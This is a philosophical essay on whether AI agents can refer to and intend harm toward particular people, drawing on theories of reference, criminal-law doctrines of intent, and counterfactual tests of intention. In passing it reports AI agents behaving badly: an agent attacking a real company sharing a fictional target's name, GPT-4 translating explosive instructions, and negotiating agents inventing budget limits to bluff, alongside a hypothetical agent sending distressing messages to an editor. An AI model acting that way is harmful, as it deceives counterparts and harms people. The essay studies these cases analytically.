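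One can accept the sergeant's report as true without drawing any conclusion about the lieutenant's mind. The shortest man needs to know what to do, and he learns that from the report. The stricter view seems more useful for deciding what an agent itself intends, because otherwise almost every task that mentions "the owner" or "the administrator" would give the agent an intention about a particular person.

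### Words that refer and agents that think

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine that a page from a book about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which starts copying it. The word "Shakespeare" on each copy refers to the poet, because a causal chain leads back to an author who was writing about him. The photocopier isn't thinking about Shakespeare. Similarly, when an agent writes "Ana Ruiz" in an email, the name could refer to her without the agent thinking about her.

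A speaker can also have one thing in mind while her words refer to another. Kripke called the first speaker's reference and the second semantic reference. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. She is referring to the wolfhound, although "deerhound" names a different breed. An agent capable of thinking about Ana could likewise be thinking about her while writing to "Anna Reyes".

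Most of the dispute about language models is about their words, so resolving it either way would leave open whether an agent thinks of the person it names.

### The case for reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might be produced. Ants might happen to trace it in the sand, or a logic student named Luke might send it in a text message. Luke has only just heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, from a one-sentence article that wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anybody.

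Luke knows nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't be what makes his use of the name refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think it refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to him. A language model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history, so having only ever received text doesn't rule out that the model refers to Peano too. They illustrate this with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen connected to his brain. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

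Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether models belong to the relevant community, and one might think that membership requires an intention to refer. Luke's case shows that this can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because he would then be referring to Gödel. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does, which even small children seem to have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have this intention.

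Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears of Napoleon and decides to call her pet aardvark "Napoleon", she isn't referring to the emperor. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to do without this intention, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. Koch examines what exactly Kripke's condition requires through the example of Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is, and her question is about him.

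Koch doubts that Martha needs a de re intention to refer to that particular man, because having one would apparently require her to know who he is. When she first picks up the name, she only needs a de dicto intention to refer to whoever other people use it for. Afterwards she needs no positive intention, as long as she doesn't decide to use the name differently. The first intention serves to keep her later use continuous with earlier use. Koch argues that a language model's design provides this continuity, because its makers build it to go on using words as its training texts use them, and it can't decide to use a name differently.

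If Koch is right about Martha, even a human speaker who has only a de dicto intention, about whoever bears the name, can refer to that person. This seems to imply that an agent's correct use of "Ana Ruiz" isn't good evidence of a de re intention about Ana, though Koch doesn't draw that conclusion.

Green agrees with Koch that the names models use refer, but thinks Koch's argument for this is more difficult than it needs to be. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts. Models build up statistical representations of words, which isn't obviously what people do, and a model without perception can't describe a ball in front of it as red. Green relies instead on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, the act of uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing that the first word is a noun and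 the second a verb. The speaker has still said that sentence, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs, even if the speaker doesn't know it does. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their usual meaning.

Koch replies to Green in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant only that models continue human practices with names, not that they do so by the same mechanism. He objects that Green makes reference too easy. Suppose Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody really has that name. He hasn't referred to that person, even though he knows grammar. He also argues that phatic acts require an intention to speak the language in question, since someone whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not said "go".

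Koch is right about the made-up name, because grammar can't connect a name with one bearer rather than another. His point about intentions is weaker, because Green could use Koch's strategy and say that design replaces the intention here too.

Several other philosophers also argue that language models can refer, but on different grounds or within narrower limits. In *Reference without Intentions in Large Language Models* (2025), Jessica Pepp argues that it is possible for these models to refer without having intentions. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy's reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, which they call an internalist rejoinder, emphasises what goes on inside speakers rather than the history of their words. They accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions, including names like "Peano", but warn against extending it to language in general. Names are the relevant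 class for the question about Ana.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that theories of reference designed around human speakers need revision before they can apply to machines. On their account, what a machine's words mean depends on what an interpreter could learn from them. Lederman and Mahowald object with the example of a frog that has evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but the frog hasn't said an English word. Cappelen and Dever (2025) have since argued that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations of what it does, then use assumptions about how mental states depend on each other to infer what other mental states it must have. If that argument succeeds, it supports both the claim that models think about things and the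 claim that their words refer.

### Which Ana?

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous words to argue that a speaker's intentions are needed to settle what her words mean. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which would mean that her intention settled what "bat" meant even though her audience had every reason to understand it differently. They say the same about pronouns. After "Sita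 saw Maya from a distance", the words "She was wearing her red glasses" could be about either woman, and only the speaker's intention decides which.

This is a serious problem for names because many people share them. Suppose the newsletter's designer is also called Ana, and the agent writes to the publisher, "Ana should apologise." If agents have no intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say there is no fact about which Ana the sentence concerns. Green discusses a similar case, in which a model has learned "Aristotle" from texts about the philosopher and texts about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He accepts that the name is ambiguous and relies on context to settle the reference where it can, since people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it. That seems reasonable for most emails. But Sita's case suggests that context doesn't always settle whom a human speaker is referring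 to, and an agent's note can be too short to provide any helpful context.

The name's history in the training texts doesn't help much to determine whom the agent means, because those texts may mention hundreds of women named Ana Ruiz, or none who edits this newsletter. Koch notes that a chatbot can also pick up a name from a user's message, although the reference is usually limited to that chat. Similarly, an agent's use of "Ana Ruiz" is connected to her mostly through its instructions and the pages it has opened.

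Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack the necessary intentions, even implicit ones. A model breaks text into fragments called tokens, which often don't match words. It gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the writer had in mind. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and a model has no indication that its input is language. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one.

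The argument about vectors is the least convincing of these. Both uses of "bat" enter the network as the same vector, but later layers combine that vector with information from the surrounding text, so the two uses needn't stay the same inside the model. Experiments are needed to show whether this also distinguishes two people named Ana. Lederman and Mahowald provide a reply to the argument about tokens. A photocopier reacts to ink and not to words, yet it reliably copies words. The units a process works with don't matter as long as it preserves the relevant feature of its input. The argument about prediction is too quick, because a trained system needn't aim at what its training rewards. Evolution rewarded human beings for reproducing, and they intend many other things.

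Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that models can simply defer to the community's use of a name. They agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that a speaker needn't know what makes her words refer, but point out that for Kripke, too, deferring to others requires an intention to defer. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects to a different claim, that a word's history generally grounds its reference. He draws on research into contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. The history of "Peano", for example, might explain why the name refers to Peano rather than Gödel without explaining why it refers to anyone.

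In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler argues that Koch misdescribes the training because a model in training doesn't process the posts as sentences. They only supply data about which words tend to follow which, much as his philosophy books would for somebody counting how often "and" occurs in them. His own discussion focuses on what a system's makers meant it to do (design intention) and on reference that its words get from elsewhere (derivative reference). Wheeler is right that counting words doesn't connect anyone to what a book is about. But a count of "and" produces only a number, while a model produces the names again, usually in sentences that suit their bearers, because people used those names in similar sentences. That makes it more like the photocopier than the person counting words, although a model, unlike a photocopier, can combine two people named Ana into one.

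### Names that a model makes up

If a model's words get their reference from human writing, a name that the model has just invented should refer to nothing. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They first defend the view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Such a system can produce new sentences that mean something. It takes over words from its training texts and puts them together in a way that depends on those texts being intelligible. If it had learned from gibberish, it would produce gibberish. New names are harder to explain, and the problem arises in these steps:

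1. If a model has no attitudes, its words can refer only by inheriting reference from people.
2. A model can introduce a name for something that nobody has ever called by that name.
3. The name can't have inherited this reference from the training texts, because they never use it for that thing.
4. No other human intention explains the reference in every relevant case.
5. So either the new name doesn't refer, or names can acquire reference in a way that standard theories don't allow, or the model has attitudes after all.

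Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In their other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe it. The training texts can't have named the parts, since the picture didn't exist yet.

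The intention needed for a model's words to refer might come from the people who rate its answers during later training, but models without that training also produce text that seems meaningful. It might instead come from the model's makers. A thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if a name referred when the first team's model produced it but not when the second team's did. This is a problem for any account that bases all of a model's reference on its designers' intentions.

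The missing intention might instead come from the user who wrote the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that feeds random prompts to the model and happens to produce the one they used. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, even though nobody had asked for anything. The intention might also come from the reader, as on Cappelen and Dever's earlier account. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising of the four accounts, but their frog example shows why it isn't satisfactory as it stands.

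The problem disappears if the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists can say that it did, if such intentions explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy for the simpler answer that made-up names of this kind don't refer.

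The Robespierre example is weaker than the picture example. The facts that GPT-4 listed also nearly fit Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and was guillotined the same day. The model may have settled on Robespierre before it began, or it may not have settled on anyone, as in the guessing game that Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds described. In that case, the name refers at most to whoever best fits the finished text. That would be reference by description, and any intention behind it might be de dicto. In the picture example, the model can go back to the picture in its context window when it uses the new names, so those names are harder to explain as disguised descriptions.

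Agents make up names during ordinary work. An agent that receives anonymous complaints might label the senders "Reader A" and "Reader B" in its notes, and then write to Reader B. Nobody else has used that label, and the agent's user may never see it. If the label refers to one sender, it does so because of what the agent itself did. Lederman and Mahowald don't consider such a case, but it seems to make their problem more practical, because the label determines who gets the next email.

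### What tools add

None of these works discusses what difference it makes if a model can open a web page, get a reply or receive camera images. Applying their theories to an agent with tools therefore goes beyond their arguments.

Suppose the agent opens the newsletter's staff page. Ana or one of her colleagues wrote it, so a short causal chain connects her with the name and address that the agent saves. Kripke's theory seems to require only this chain and the intention to borrow the name, or whatever replaces that intention in an agent. The training texts need not have mentioned her. But the page may be months old, and the agent may have combined it with a profile of another Ana Ruiz. Its notes would then contain information about two women, and on Recanati's theory it would be unclear whose file this was.

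Evans would also require the agent to know which person it was dealing with. The agent could work out from the page that she was the only editor of the newsletter in May. That description fits only her, but a thought that relies on it alone is hard to distinguish from a de dicto thought about whoever was editor in May. Her email address doesn't solve this problem, because strictly it singles out a mailbox.

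A reply from Ana provides a stronger connection because what she writes depends on what the agent has just asked her. Suppose the agent has noted that she wrote the article. She answers that she only commissioned it, and the agent corrects its notes and changes its next request. The agent is now getting information from one person, who can correct its mistakes about her. If the agent has mental states at all, this is close to what a mental file on Ana would need.

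The reply doesn't guarantee that the agent can recognise her. Suppose Ben answers from Ana's account for a week. A friend might notice that the messages don't sound like her, or ask about something only she would know. An agent that could do the same would meet Evans's requirement much better than one that accepted anything from the right address. People also fail such tests, and someone deceived by an impostor can still have thoughts about the real Ana, so the ability only needs to be reasonably good.

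A camera could let an agent think about a particular person without relying on a description. Green suggests that models may be unable to grasp what a speaker means by pointing out a visible object, because models have no perception, and Koch agrees that they have none. Models that receive only text may lack perception. But suppose an agent receives live video of a lobby, picks out a woman and keeps turning the camera to follow her. It continuously gets new information from her and can single her out without knowing her name or anything true only of her. If the agent can think at all, this seems to satisfy Evans's condition about perception for as long as she is in view. A single photograph would do less to satisfy the condition, because the agent couldn't use it to follow her as she moved.

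After the agent sees the woman, it still has to connect her with the Ana in its notes, perhaps by comparing her face with the picture on the staff page. If the woman is Ana's sister and the agent mistakes her for Ana, it will save what it sees of the sister under Ana's name. It might then email Ana to say that it saw her in the lobby that morning, when she was at home.

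## Legal and causal tests of whether a person was the intended target

An AI agent that mistakes Ana's sister for Ana might threaten the wrong woman. Criminal courts have long had to deal with similar mistakes by human defendants, whose thoughts they cannot observe directly. More recently, computer scientists have turned parts of the legal concept of intent into definitions that apply to software.

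### Aims and side effects

Lawyers distinguish direct intent from oblique intent. Someone directly intends a result if he acts in order to bring it about, whether as an end or as a means. He doesn't have to want it for its own sake or think it likely. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. An English court held in 1960 that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because that was his means of exposing the corruption. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss also directly intends to kill, since otherwise people could attempt unlikely killings with impunity.

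Someone obliquely intends a result if he foresees it as virtually certain but doesn't aim at it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, uses the example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. An English jury may convict him of murder on that basis. On one of the Law Commission's formulations, he intends the deaths even if the bomb is unreliable, because they are virtually certain if his plan succeeds.

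Suppose a human assistant sends Ana a harsh message that is virtually certain to distress her. If he expects her distress to make her give in, he directly intends it. If he is relying on the legal argument in the message and would be glad if she stayed calm, he intends her distress only obliquely. Oblique intent requires very little thought about the victim. Someone who bombs a plane may have no idea who is on it, so any intention he has concerns whoever happens to be aboard. Finding that someone obliquely intended to hurt Ana therefore would not show that she was his target.

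Courts have also had to decide how to treat conditional intentions. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill anyone, because he would have used violence only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, although Ashton notes that other courts have accepted similar ones. A plan to press whoever is the editor has much the same form, since the planner intends to press Ana if she is the editor and Ben if he is. By the Supreme Court's reasoning, a threat to Ana would still be intentional even though Ben would have received it if he had been the editor.

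### Hitting the wrong person

*R v Latimer* (1886) is the standard English case of a blow that hits the wrong person. Latimer quarrelled with a man in a pub and swung his belt at him. The belt glanced off and badly cut the face of Ellen Rolston, who was standing nearby. The jury found that he had hit her by accident, but the court upheld his conviction for maliciously wounding her. Lawyers call this transferred malice because they treat Latimer's malice towards the man as if it had been towards Rolston.

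In the Prussian case of Rose and Rosahl, the attacker hit the person he was aiming at. Rosahl had promised Rose a reward for killing a carpenter named Schliebe. Rose waited by a road in the dark, mistook a seventeen-year-old named Harnisch for Schliebe, and shot him dead. In 1859 Prussia's highest court held that the mistake excused neither man, so Rose was guilty of murder and Rosahl of inciting it.

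Rose saw Harnisch, aimed at him and meant to kill him, whereas Latimer had no intention about Rolston. If seeing someone is enough for a singular thought, as Evans held, then Rose had a de re intention to kill Harnisch, along with a false belief that Harnisch was Schliebe. He also had an older intention to kill Schliebe, which he failed to carry out.

Courts usually convict in both kinds of case because offences such as murder and wounding require an intention to harm a person, not necessarily the person harmed. Rose intended to kill a human being and killed one. It would also be odd if Rose's guilt depended on how dark the road was, or if Latimer benefited from his poor aim. But courts will transfer intention only within limits. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting, missed them and broke a window. The court quashed his conviction for malicious damage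 because an intention to hurt people isn't an intention to damage property.

When a blow misses its target and hits someone else, German courts generally convict the attacker of attempting to harm the person he aimed at and, where there is such an offence, of negligently harming the person he hit. This seems a more accurate account of what he intended than transferred intent, which treats him as having intended to harm the person he hit. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, list transferred intent among the doctrines that let courts treat people as having intended outcomes they didn't consciously aim for. A conviction that relies on it is therefore not evidence that the victim was the target.

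If the user of an AI agent is on trial, the kind of error the agent made could matter. Suppose a user tells an agent to threaten Ana Ruiz and it threatens someone else with the same name, much as an agent in 2026 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. This looks like a stray blow if the agent is only the user's weapon, but like a mistake about identity if the agent is more like Rose, who picked out his victim himself. An English court could convict the user either way, but a German court might have to decide which kind of error it was.

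English courts also convict people of attempting crimes against victims who don't exist. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a court judges the defendant's intention by the facts as he believed them to be. In one case Ashton cites, the victim was an identity an undercover police officer had made up. So even if "Ana Ruiz" were only a pen name, someone who posted poison to her could be guilty of attempted murder. The court wouldn't have to decide whether he could have a singular thought about a woman who never existed, because intending to kill some person is enough.

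### Turning intent into a calculation

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner define intention by comparing an agent's action with what it could have done instead. They represent the agent's view of the world as a causal model, with variables (such as whether a bomb is on the plane), equations for how the variables depend on each other, and probabilities for whatever is left to chance. The agent also has a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete outcome for how good it would be, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agent intends to affect a variable if some other action would have been at least as good had the variable still taken the value that the chosen action gives it.

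*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies this definition to a plane's owner who bombs it for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth a negative amount k, which isn't bad enough to stop him. Bombing the plane is therefore worth 100 + k. If the insurance paid out anyway and nobody died, going shopping would be worth 101, which is more than bombing the plane, so he intends the payout. If the passengers were going to die anyway but there was no payout, going shopping would be worth 1 + k, which is still far less than bombing the plane, so their deaths are not part of his reason for bombing it.

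This is the right answer for direct intent, but it leaves out the oblique intent that can make the owner a murderer in English law. Ashton therefore adds a second definition. A person who acts to bring about one outcome obliquely intends a separate side effect if its probability is above some threshold, given either the action alone or the action and the success of his aim. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the plan works, so the owner obliquely intends them.

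In his other paper, Ashton builds a definition of direct intent from legal sources. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- It can foresee, by its own estimate, that its action may cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or it has an alternative that it expects to be less likely to cause it.

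The second half of the last condition seems too broad. Someone who goes to the dentist could have avoided the pain by staying at home, so on this definition she directly intends the pain, which Ashton treats as a side effect. He argues that the condition reflects what courts do when, for example, a defendant has fired a loaded gun at someone's head. It is a sensible way to infer an aim in such a case, but it doesn't define an aim.

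### Ward's test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison. Under the simplest form of its test, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The test also counts means as intended. Before a robot can fetch coffee, it has to get beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off. It intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was guaranteed to happen.

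One of Ward and colleagues' two refinements to the test covers actions done for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough to make her give. If she were guaranteed only the deduction, keeping her money would still be worse than giving, but if she were guaranteed all three outcomes, keeping it would be just as good. Under the refined test, Alice intends every outcome in a smallest set whose guarantee would make keeping her money just as good. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend this because it isn't in the set.

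The other refinement deals with outcomes that an agent wants but that happen by luck. If a spy sends false signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, a signal might get lost and a submarine might sail into a minefield by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it, so the test also looks for a smallest set of circumstances in which guaranteeing the outcome matters.

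The full definition compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation the agent may face. If EU is expected utility, π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative, then the agent intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W when:

- EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y set in W to whatever π would have produced), and
- no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies this inequality.

Ward and colleagues argue that their definition solves two problems with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, on which an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome only if it is the best one possible. Suppose a video app's algorithm is rewarded for as long as its user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. The older definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when he is asleep, while the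 newer one implies that it intends this only when its choice of video affects whether he keeps watching. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

### Louis and his uncle

Since the model is the agent's own, what the agent intends depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a case that philosophers have discussed at length. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. In his model the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so guaranteeing the pedestrian's death would give him nothing he wanted.

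Rose, by contrast, believed that the person on the road was the man he had agreed to kill. If that person had been certain to die anyway and Rose had still been sure of his reward, he could have gone home. So by Ward's test, Rose intended the death of the person in front of him. Latimer didn't intend to wound Rolston, because a guarantee that she would be cut would have given him no reason to leave his belt on. The test distinguishes the two cases, although English law would convict both men.

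An agent could be in Louis's position. Suppose that while planning how to press Ana, it sends a harsh reply to an anonymous complaint that Ana happens to have written, and the reply upsets her. In the agent's model, the person who complained is somebody else, so the agent didn't intend the reply to upset Ana, even if it planned to upset her the next day.

### What happened when they tried it

An outside observer usually can't read an agent's causal model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The observer changes the world to guarantee an outcome, then checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy after any such change and would switch policies only when it gains by doing so.

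Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to experiments that other researchers had run on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues couldn't check every possible set of outcomes, so strictly the first agent's result shows only that getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own.

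The first agent was heading for the place where the coin had always been, but until the researchers moved the coin, anyone watching would have thought the agent was after the coin itself. Similarly, an agent that seems to be after Ana could be after whoever is in her position.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical attention.

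In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana for breakfast, but kept hinting if he suggested an apple. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", so it got him to say "monkey" first and then went back to hinting at the fruit. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting him to say "banana", and it never intended him to say "apple".

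The last demonstration went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused to translate them when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

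These were single exchanges chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how reliably GPT-4 would respond the same way. They also don't show whether GPT-4 intended anything about a particular person. It was told to make "the user" say "banana", and nobody tested what it would do if a different user took over.

### The harsh message

Suppose the agent can send Ana, who is still the editor, either a harsh message or a polite one. It gains 1 unit of utility if the article is withdrawn and loses 0.1 by sending either message. The harsh message gets the article withdrawn with probability 0.6, and the polite one with probability 0.3. The agent sends the harsh message, which distresses Ana. To test whether it intended her distress, we guarantee that the polite message would distress her too.

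| Message | Chance of withdrawal | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Polite, with Ana's distress guaranteed, if harshness works by distressing her | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Polite, with Ana's distress guaranteed, if harshness works by its legal argument | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the harsh message works by distressing Ana, the guarantee makes the polite message just as good, so the agent intended her distress. If it works by its legal argument, the guarantee changes nothing, and her distress was a side effect. Even then, a court could find that a human sender obliquely intended her distress if he knew it was virtually certain.

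The message might also work in both ways. Suppose Ana's distress alone would raise the polite message's chance of success to 0.5, the legal argument alone would raise it to 0.4, and the two together would raise it to 0.6. Guaranteeing her distress then makes the polite message worth 0.4, which isn't enough, but guaranteeing both makes it worth 0.5. The agent therefore intended both, just as Alice had several reasons for giving to charity.

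Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measuring intention by degree, for agents that make decisions under uncertainty. His "intention quotient" compares the probability of an event under the agent's actual policy with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy would give it:

- (actual probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A quotient near 1 means that the agent acted almost as if it were trying to bring the event about. A separate measure, agency, shows how much influence the agent had. Suppose the harsh message would distress Ana with probability 0.9 and the polite one with probability 0.1, and the agent has no other options. Sending the harsh message gives a quotient of 1, even if her distress was only a side effect, so we can't infer from a single decision whether the agent intended it. The alternative scenarios that Cano Córdoba's method also generates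 could help. If we added a gentle message with the same legal argument and the agent chose it, the quotient would fall sharply.

### When Ben takes over

Now suppose Ben has replaced Ana and the agent knows it. Ana can no longer withdraw the article and has no influence over Ben. Ben reacts to messages exactly as Ana did, and harshness works by causing distress. A harsh message to Ben is worth 0.5 and a polite one 0.2. A harsh message to Ana is worth −0.1, since it has the same downside as before and can't achieve anything.

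An agent that cares only about the withdrawal will send Ben the harsh message. If Ben were certain to be distressed whichever message the agent sent, the value of the polite message would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, but if Ana were certain to be distressed, it would stay at 0.2. So the agent now intends to distress Ben and does not intend to distress Ana.

Suppose that after dealing with Ben, the agent sends Ana another harsh message. It can't be doing so to get the article withdrawn, so if it has a reason at all, something else about the message must be worth more than 0.1 to it. Suppose Ana's distress is worth 0.4 in itself and the message is certain to cause it. Sending the message is then worth 0.3, and leaving her alone is worth nothing. If her distress were guaranteed whatever the agent did, leaving her alone would be worth 0.4 and the agent would not send the message. The agent therefore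 intends to distress her. Guaranteeing Ben's distress would not change its decision.

Since nobody could look up how much a real agent values Ana's distress, a researcher could tell the agent that Ana is already very upset and see whether it stops messaging her. The researcher could then tell it the same about Ben. If only the news about Ana stops the messages, the agent was targeting her and not whoever edits the newsletter.

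While the agent still thinks Ana is the editor, "Ana is distressed" and "the editor is distressed" are true in the same circumstances in its model, so we can't guarantee one without the other. Under the test, Ana's distress would count as an intended means to the withdrawal, but we couldn't use the test to determine whether she mattered to the agent for any reason other than being the editor.

### What the test needs

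The result of the test depends on which variables the observer chooses. The calculation above used separate variables for Ana's distress and Ben's, which assumes that the agent distinguishes between them. The agent's own model might contain only a variable for how the person who reads the editor's mailbox feels. If we call that variable "Ana's distress", the test will seem to show an intention about Ana. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the observer's causal model has to match the agent's. This requirement is especially hard to meet when the question is whether an intention concerns one individual, because we would already need to know whether the agent represents Ana as an individual.

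Some of the guarantees are also hard to interpret. If Ana received a polite message but was distressed by something else, such as bad news from home, her distress might not affect what she did about the article. The result in the table assumes that distress from any source would have made her give in. Ashton raises a similar worry about Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which requires a value for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout without an explosion.

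The test also works only if the agent's preferences stay stable. Telling the agent that Ana is already upset could make it more compassionate, and it may then stop writing to her even though it never wanted to upset her. The test would wrongly show that it had intended to upset her. Repeating the test with different wordings would help, as would letting the agent discover for itself that Ana's distress is guaranteed.

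Finally, the behavioural version of the test can't establish that a system has intentions. Ward and colleagues admit that anything that adapts to changes in its surroundings may pass, which would include a thermostat. They think ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent. That seems reasonable to an interpretationist, but a planning theorist would also want evidence of commitment. If we have other grounds for thinking a system has intentions, the test is more useful for finding out what they are.

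### Proposals for the law

Gervais and Nay think the law can do without an answer to that question. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's inner state. A court may enforce a contract that one party claims he signed as a joke, and it may convict a company, which has no mind. They would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, on the basis of five factors:

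- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for instance whether it deals with children.

To support the factor about persistence, they asked an agent to build a web server and created obstacles, such as removing software it needed. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In another experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and always reached an agreement. They also bluffed without being told to, for instance by inventing budget limits. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran most of this work with little human steering, so an independent replication would be useful.

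Only the factors about initiative and persistence are evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The others are reasons for holding someone responsible. If nobody can explain why an agent wrote to Ana, that may justify making its owner pay, but it doesn't make it more likely that the agent was targeting her. Gervais and Nay would probably accept this, since they say that their factors don't establish intent in a metaphysical sense. They also reject criminal guilt for the AI system and want responsibility to stay with the people and companies behind it. For example, a company may be reckless if it knows its agents pursue goals persistently and uses them in dangerous settings without safeguards.

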